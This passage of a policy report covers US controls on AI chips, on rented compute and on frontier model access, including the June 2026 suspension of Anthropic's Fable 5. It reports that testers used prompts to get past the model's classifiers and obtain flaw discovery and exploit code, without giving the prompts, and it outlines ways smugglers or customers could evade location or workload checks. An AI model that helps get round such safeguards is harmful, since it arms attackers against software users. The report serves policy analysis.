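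The consistent result across scenarios suggests that the ranking does not depend on one particular choice of inputs, but the scenarios are all simulations, which do not measure how real smugglers would respond. Feldgoise concedes that the delay check has serious limitations. He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

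### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The definition is broad enough that facility inspections, company attestations and location signals could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which to require. The law's strength would depend heavily on that decision, because a company attestation is little more than a signed promise.

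The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compared the committee's version with the May 2025 original and found that most deadlines had been pushed back. The last column shows the latest dates if the March version became law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
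|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

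Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, caused the delays. The association's public criticism in March 2026 can't have caused the change to the first deadline, because the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had already changed "180 days" to "one year" in July 2025. Earlier lobbying may have played a part. A text filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline.

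The reporting rule may be the most important part. A report would be due whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Liability for a reseller's diversion usually depends on what the supplier knew, and a supplier with a failed location check on record could no longer plausibly claim it had no warning. But if the law covered a million chips and 1% of them remained unconfirmed after the repair period, BIS would receive reports on 10,000 chips, most of which had probably not been diverted.

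The duty applies when somebody exports, resells or transfers a chip, so it would do little about smuggled chips already running in China. The direct cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), puts spending at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on the day of Huang's hearing that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The House's final version of the defence bill included both it and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track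 after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's development work are evidence that the check is possible. The association's objection that it is untested is stronger, since no public evidence shows how the check performs against organised smugglers.

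Opponents also worry about privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what it was computing. It adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect more invasive data about their customers' chips. These arguments answer the fear of spying on customers' work better than they answer a foreign government that objects to any American location check inside its data centres.

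Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A data centre that knows the inspection date can borrow chips or, as in the Super Micro allegations, set up replicas. Periodic inspections can still be unannounced, so Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations. It would have to adapt the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald recommend, in which the company submits its documents and the names of its representatives before each inspection. Keeping both on file permanently would let inspectors check them without announcing a visit.

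Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, a problem better timing wouldn't fix. An American firm might be using a chip in Singapore to serve its customers, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train a model. The delay check would give the same result in both cases, because a customer in Beijing can use the chip over the internet without moving it.

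## Screening customers who rent computing power

A company in Beijing that cannot buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent one in another country over the internet. This was usually lawful until 19 November 2026, because US export controls applied to selling and moving chips but not to renting out time on them. Section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect that day, closes much of this gap. Operators of data centres outside the United States must now find out which of their large customers have a Chinese parent.

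### Why renting did not count as exporting

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents compute receives none of these. The customer sends a program and data to the data centre, which runs the program on its chips and sends back the results. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about the rules, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS applied similar reasoning to a provider's own staff in a 2011 opinion, concluding that a provider did not need an export licence merely because a foreign network administrator could see what customers stored.

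These opinions fitted badly with the later chip controls. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that from November 2023, a Chinese cloud company needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a data centre outside China. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to that company. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes Chinese firms working with data-centre companies in countries without an embargo, many in Southeast Asia. Two of the region's largest data-centre borrowers, DayOne and Bridge, rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (虎嗅网, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site.

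Export controls did cover some uses of rented computing power. In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would train a model for a Chinese-owned customer to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls.

Some analysts thought the US should leave the gap open. Just before the new rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that renting to Chinese developers brings profits to American companies and gives China slightly less reason to use its own chips. Renting also lets the US monitor what those developers do and cut them off almost instantly.

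No general US rule at the time required a Malaysian data centre to record or report what a Chinese customer was computing, which weakens the argument about monitoring. Cutting a customer off also achieves little once training is finished, because the model's weights are a file that the customer can copy to Beijing the same day. Egan and Heim had argued in 2023 that rented compute allows more precise control than chip sales, since a provider can limit the amount and suspend access at any time. They concluded that governments should make providers screen their customers.

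### Attempts to close the gap

Under the Department of Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal, the US government would have learned who was renting compute and which foreign customers were training large models. The proposal would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting unless the department issued a separate order against that company or its country. It also covered only US providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian operator that bought its own chips and sold its own service.

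The department had not issued a final version by December 2026, so nobody has to comply with the proposal. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on AI in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on training runs. The customer-identification programmes are based on a separate order, issued in 2021, on cyberattacks.

The AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to restrict China's access to compute through offshore data centres, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but BIS never enforced it.

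Congress has considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their movement. BIS would still have to write rules under the new power. The bill had passed the House by mid-November 2026, and on 4 December *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among legislation still pending.

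The November 2026 rule relies on the existing powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This could matter to operators, who will have to ask BIS to explain a rule that another department wrote.

### Section 744.24 step by step

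Suppose a German-owned operator near Frankfurt orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and plans to rent 800 of them to a Dublin company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The sale needs no licence under the destination and ownership tests, because the buyer is German. Section 744.24 adds a test of the buyer's customers.

The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. The seller therefore has to ask the operator about its customers, and the operator has to ask the Dublin company who owns it. BIS decides applications case by case.

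The EAR normally exempt some foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US parts. Morrison Foerster point out that this exception does not apply here, so nobody can avoid the licence requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the 800 chips for the Dublin company come to 12,640,000 and the seller needs a licence. If the company rented only 750, the total would be 11,850,000 and this section would not require a licence.

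The operator might try to split the order between Frankfurt and Madrid, so that each site has 400 chips and provides only 6,320,000 TPP. But BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. If the Dublin company instead rented 400 chips from each of two unrelated operators, neither would have an obvious reason to add the other's chips to its own.

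It is less clear whether to count several customers separately or together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Three Chinese-owned customers with 300 H100s each would be well below the threshold separately but above it together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on how to aggregate customers. Until BIS settles the question, a cautious operator will count such customers together.

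The ownership test is the same one that applies to chip sales, so the company's Dublin address doesn't exempt it. The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, so it would still apply if a Dutch reseller rented the 800 chips and passed them on to the Dublin company, although the Frankfurt operator would have more trouble finding out.

If all the customers are European when the chips arrive and the Dublin company signs a contract two years later, the operator would need a licence before providing more than 12,000,000 TPP, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. This is because the EAR treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", which can need a licence just as a sale can. BIS can therefore regulate the rental without classifying renting as exporting. Wiley says this materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

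This legal method does not cover chips in the United States, because they have not been exported and so cannot be transferred within a foreign country. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS the power to regulate that use. The US government can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but a model trained in either place is equally easy to copy to China.

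The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users, may cover a lot of work at companies such as ByteDance. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security.

### How much computing the threshold allows

A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would fill 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. Nvidia lists the H100's top speed as about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800 per chip.

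The amount of training those chips can do is

FLOP = (TPP ÷ 16) × 10¹² × utilisation × seconds,

if they work in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the fraction of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 12,000,000 TPP delivers 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year.

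The table repeats the calculation for two chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, the B200 and the B300.

| | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| Top speed at 4 bits | Not supported | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | About 760 | About 333 | 200 |
| FLOP in 90 days (16 bits, 40% utilisation) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
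| FLOP in a year | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The B200 reaches the threshold with fewer chips but delivers the same amount of training, because TPP already accounts for speed. At the threshold, B300s deliver a third less training. The TPP formula uses a chip's highest result, and the B300 is unusually fast at 4 bits, so its TPP overstates its speed at 16 bits. A customer can rent two of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks and stay below the threshold, but renting three would exceed it.

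These figures depend on the assumptions. An H100 customer who trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation could do twice as much, about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That would exceed the European Union's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. At 16-bit precision, a customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law. But a customer below the threshold could still do serious work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. 760 chips would finish that run in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore stay just below the threshold and train two models of that size a year, although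 DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. A company that rented this much from each of several unrelated operators could do more, though less efficiently.

### Services that began before the rule

Many operators were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. To continue, they need to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

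That is an odd penalty, since BIS could have said that continuing without a licence would be a violation, punishable by a fine. Perhaps the reason is that an operator whose chips arrived lawfully and whose customers have not changed may not be exporting or transferring anything. BIS may have a stronger legal basis for refusing such an operator its next shipment than for fining it for the last one. The threat is still serious for a company that expects to buy new chips every year or two.

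The legal status of the earlier services is also in dispute. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", while Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's assertions about earlier projects contestable. If those projects were already illegal, an operator or its suppliers could face penalties for past transactions.

The operators can cite the advisory opinions. Wiley writes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence. The best opposing argument relies on the ownership test of November 2023, which applied to chips "destined for" a company with a Chinese parent. If an operator built a data centre to one Chinese customer's specifications and gave that customer sole use of the servers for their whole working life, BIS could argue that the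 chips were destined for the customer and that the rental was really a sale. This argument would be much weaker against an operator with hundreds of customers on monthly contracts.

BIS's guidance of May 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. It let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips, but the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reports that this applied to operators "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". The two sides disagree about whether renting to Chinese companies was consistent with the EAR.

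Suppliers and banks reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had asked the makers of its AI servers to stop supplying Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that operators with Chinese customers were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. The new licence requirement for chip sales to those countries probably caused some of this, so the reaction does not show the effect of section 744.24 alone.

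Banks have a direct interest in who an operator's customers are, because rental contracts or chips often secure the banks' loans. 虎嗅网, citing Bloomberg, reports about $49 billion of loans to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region since 2023. In one example, GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, was seeking a $300 million loan to buy chips for a data centre in Thailand that would serve the Chinese company Tencent. The draft agreement required GMI to repay the whole loan early if the US put Tencent on its list of restricted entities. Under the new rule, the licence requirement applies to Tencent because its headquarters are in China, whether or not the company is on any list. At the $31,000 per chip in the Super Micro case, the loan would buy about 9,700 chips, well over ten times the threshold number of H100s.

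### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer without opening its files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could keep records for AI regulators, verify what customers report and enforce the rules against them, mostly with information the providers already have. A regulator would need to know who the customer is, how much compute it has used, and whether it is training a model or running one.

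Identity should be the easiest of these to establish for large customers. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 760 of them cost about $13 million a year. A customer spending that much will have negotiated a contract, passed a credit check and met a salesperson, so asking for ownership documents adds little work. A shell company can still deceive the provider, as it can a chip seller. But the provider deals with the customer for months or years, so it has more chances than a chip seller to notice that the engineers, payments or internet connections come from somewhere unexpected.

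Egan and Heim designed their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme around this difference between large and small customers. Providers would identify customers above a compute threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The government would need enough technical staff to act on the reports. It would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes, since customers could otherwise rent from a foreign provider that doesn't screen them.

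Compute accounting converts the chip-hours on a customer's bill into operations. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could perform at most about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit work. A better guess is about 4.1 × 10²⁴, which assumes 40% utilisation. If a law set its threshold at 10²⁵, the provider would have to investigate further or ask the customer for its own figure.

Section 744.24 does not require this calculation because its threshold is based on capacity, so an operator only needs to know which chips it has assigned to which customer.

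Workload classification means identifying the kind of work a customer is running from signs the provider can observe with its power meters and network equipment. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips usually work in step for weeks. They draw a lot of power fairly steadily and exchange results at regular intervals, with little traffic outside the data centre. When a company runs a finished model for the public, demand rises and falls with the time of day, and requests and answers constantly flow in and out of the data centre.

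The signs are less reliable when a job is unusual or the customer is trying to disguise it. A customer can add artificial traffic, pause a training run or mix it with other work, though each of these wastes expensive computing time. An operator that supplies only a building and electricity to a customer with its own servers can measure the power but may know little about the network inside.

The recommender exemption is hard to apply with this method because companies also train recommender systems on large numbers of AI chips. Evidence of training therefore does not show whether a Chinese retailer is improving its product suggestions or building a general language model. The two can differ in how they use memory and networks, but nobody has shown that an operator could reliably distinguish them when a customer disguises one as the other. The operator will probably rely on the customer's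 contract and written explanations, perhaps with an occasional technical inspection.

### Auditing the provider

All these methods assume the operator is honest. A compute provisioning audit checks this by comparing the chips a provider has with the chip-hours it says its customers used.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, which could provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. The bills account for 15 million, and maintenance records and idle time account for another 3 million. The remaining 3.6 million chip-hours are equivalent to 1,667 chips running continuously for the 90 days. If the chips were H100s, an unrecorded customer could be using more than twice the threshold.

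The gap might also come from poor record-keeping, and a dishonest operator could describe the hidden customer's chips as idle. The auditor would therefore compare the records with the electricity bill, since a busy chip uses far more power than an idle one. The auditor also needs an independent count of the chips, because an operator could eliminate the gap by leaving 1,667 chips off its inventory.

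A foreign government could help with that count. According to 虎嗅网, Malaysia's trade minister told Reuters that the country was considering a law requiring data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are and which AI chips they have imported. The stated aim is to stop companies from re-exporting the chips, but the records would also give an auditor a starting figure.

### Which parts are in use

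Providers already do much of the measurement for commercial reasons, but few are legally required to use it for screening.

| Part of the system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Routine, for billing and operations |
| Finding the ultimate parent of customers above 12,000,000 TPP | Necessary since 19 November 2026 for data centres abroad that use controlled chips |
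| Screening remote users of licensed chips in China | A licence condition for certain chips since January 2026 |
| Identifying all foreign customers of US cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, never made final |
| Reporting foreign customers' large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, never made final |
| Classifying workloads for a regulator | Research; no US rule requires it |
| Regular provisioning audits of all large providers | No US rule requires them |

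BIS will have difficulty checking whether buyers in China meet the condition for licensed chips, which it published in the Federal Register.

The binding rules mainly cover who customers are and how much computing power they rent. That is enough for an export control aimed at Chinese companies, but it doesn't show governments what customers are doing with the computing power. A safety rule would need reports on large training runs regardless of who owns the company running them, and no US rule currently requires cloud providers to file such reports.

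### The privacy objection

Customers use rented computers for medical records, unreleased products and legal work, and many will dislike the idea of their provider watching them for a government. Heim and colleagues called balancing confidentiality with reducing risk a critical challenge. They proposed relying on billing and technical data because the provider then doesn't have to read what customers store or compute.

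That reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it. Suppose a provider that develops its own AI models sees a rival rent 20,000 chips and use them steadily for three months. It can guess that a large new model is coming, and roughly when, without seeing the rival's code. Providers often know this already, but if they had to analyse and report such patterns, more people would learn of it. A provider could limit how far the information spreads by keeping its screening staff separate from its model developers, and a regulator could ask only for a report that a customer has passed a threshold, instead of the full usage record.

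The number of people affected matters too. The 2024 proposal would have covered all foreign customers of US providers, including someone renting a small server for a personal website, who has little to do with the risk it was meant to address. Section 744.24 mainly affects companies with multimillion-dollar contracts. They have trade secrets to protect, but they can reasonably be expected to tell a supplier who owns them.

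Foreign operators have a different complaint, which is that they would have to describe their customers to US officials to get a licence. The German operator in the earlier example would have to do this for a customer in Dublin, although both companies are in the European Union. BIS can reply that it controls only what happens to chips made with US technology. That may be enough under US law, but European customers may still prefer a provider whose chips don't come with this condition.

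The recommender exemption makes the privacy problem worse for the customers who rely on it. A Chinese retailer that accepts the licence requirement has to disclose its owner, but one that claims the exemption also has to convince the operator that its computing qualifies. The more carefully the operator checks, the more it learns about the retailer's business. An operator that doesn't want to judge whether the exemption applies can still ask BIS for a licence, but it then has to wait for a decision.

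## Screening who may use a frontier model

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers handles every request and answer, whereas a data-centre operator has to infer what its customers are doing. The developer can refuse individual requests or close an account. In June 2026 the US government tried to use this control to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

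### What the developer controls

Suppose a security engineer at an Ohio hospital wants to use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, to look for flaws in the hospital's booking software. She first needs an account, which requires only a registration form, an email address and an internet address, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. The developer of a model can ask for more, such as an identity document or proof of employment, and can refuse customers from whole regions. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

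The developer can also check each request. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers during the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set them to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some probably harmless ones as a safety margin. If the classifiers block the engineer, she gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse later. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy causes real problems with customers.

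The engineer may well be blocked, because an attacker would ask for the same thing. A classifier that reads only the request cannot tell whether she has permission to test the software. Tightening it to stop more attackers also blocks more defenders. A tier for vetted users eases this trade-off by using information about who the user is, which comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic built two products on the same underlying model for this purpose. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

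### Vetted tiers for cybersecurity and biology

The argument for such tiers is called "differential access". Its supporters expect attackers to get powerful tools eventually, by stealing a model, downloading an open-weight one or building their own. A developer that refuses everyone in the meantime leaves defenders no better prepared. If it gives defenders the tool a few months early, they can find and repair flaws before attackers start looking.

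How tightly to restrict a tool then depends on what it can do. A tool that explains a virus warning can go to anyone. One that writes working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) might go to security researchers whose identity and record the developer has checked. One that rivals a state's own hackers might go to a handful of organisations. The developer would choose among applicants by how much depends on them and whether they can keep the tool secure. A company that maintains software for a thousand hospitals should rank above any one hospital, because each flaw it repairs protects them all.

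The cybersecurity programmes of 2026 admit organisations by name. Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic has announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On the same day, the government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that, in Anthropic's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A small town's water company also fits that description, but it is less likely than a national grid operator to have the staff to use the tool safely or the contacts to get on the list.

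A developer has fewer checks to make if it admits organisations rather than individuals. It can interview 150 applicants, ask each to name its users and agree on what they may test. It then relies on each organisation to control its own staff, much as a chip designer relies on its resellers.

A biology tier would need different evidence. A question about how a virus enters human cells could come from a vaccine laboratory or from somebody planning harm, so the developer could ask about the applicant's institution, its biosafety oversight and the project. A head start helps defenders less in biology than in software, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to test, make and distribute. The case for vetted access in biology therefore depends more on allowing useful research than on getting ahead of attackers.

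### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. R Street reports that the president had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders objected. The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models it covers.

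A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the findings, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the warning came from inside the model's supply chain.

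At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a single company that a named activity now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to chip exporters, about specific customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but not permanent US residents. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane.

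David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account. He said that a trusted partner had shown a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that the letter was a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's version, in which a tester had found a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known.

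Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the order was withholding from foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

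That is a good answer about this particular bypass, but it does less to address the fear behind the order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broad enough bypass would give the public Mythos 5's abilities. Nobody had found one by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks somebody probably will eventually.

The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of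 diversion risks.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

The figure of over 100 comes from *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). After the requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, some of them abroad, would regain access to Mythos 5.

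In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government on standards, DW reports, citing a letter that Reuters saw. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented a customer suing over the order, objected that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

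Some observers suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order. In August, a federal judge sided with Anthropic over the Pentagon's measures, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. The ruling did not address the Commerce Department's motives. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that the government's concern about such models extended beyond Anthropic, but only Anthropic received a letter with legal force.

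### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

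The second ground fits the order badly, because the letter treated a Canadian nurse the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but find no precedent for using that concern to cover every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

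It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The model's weights fit this definition best, but customers never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the bypass.

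The government therefore had to treat use of the model as a "release" of it. But BIS had said for years that remote access to computing is not an export, in the same opinions that once left rented compute uncontrolled. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress, which counts against the view that BIS already had that power.

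The government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model by using it. With enough questions and answers, the rival can train its own model to behave like the original, so access may eventually transfer much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Skilled people can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the EAR expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. The comparison shows that the regulations tolerate some risk of extraction, but they may not tolerate the risk from model copying, which can be far more systematic.

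Rozenshtein suggests another route, which is to treat the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the controlled technology. Instructions for building a controlled cyber tool might qualify as information necessary to develop it, and the user clearly receives those instructions. That could support a control on certain kinds of answers. To justify also blocking harmless answers, such as recipes and essays, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

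In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and arguing about the technical merits afterwards. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and this is the cautious course if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities. The argument is reasonable for an emergency of a few days, but it would be more persuasive if the letter had said how Anthropic could contest the facts, or what would end the emergency.

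No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some controls. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. BIS's November rule on rented compute did not resolve the question either, because it regulates only the chips.

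### An order that needed a check nobody had built

Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationality, and an internet address is a poor guide to it. It would class an American on holiday in Toronto as foreign and a Canadian working in Seattle as American, even if neither was disguising their location. Screening is harder for business customers, because Anthropic's contract is with the company, which may have staff of many nationalities. If the company has built an app on the model, the app's users may have no relationship with Anthropic.

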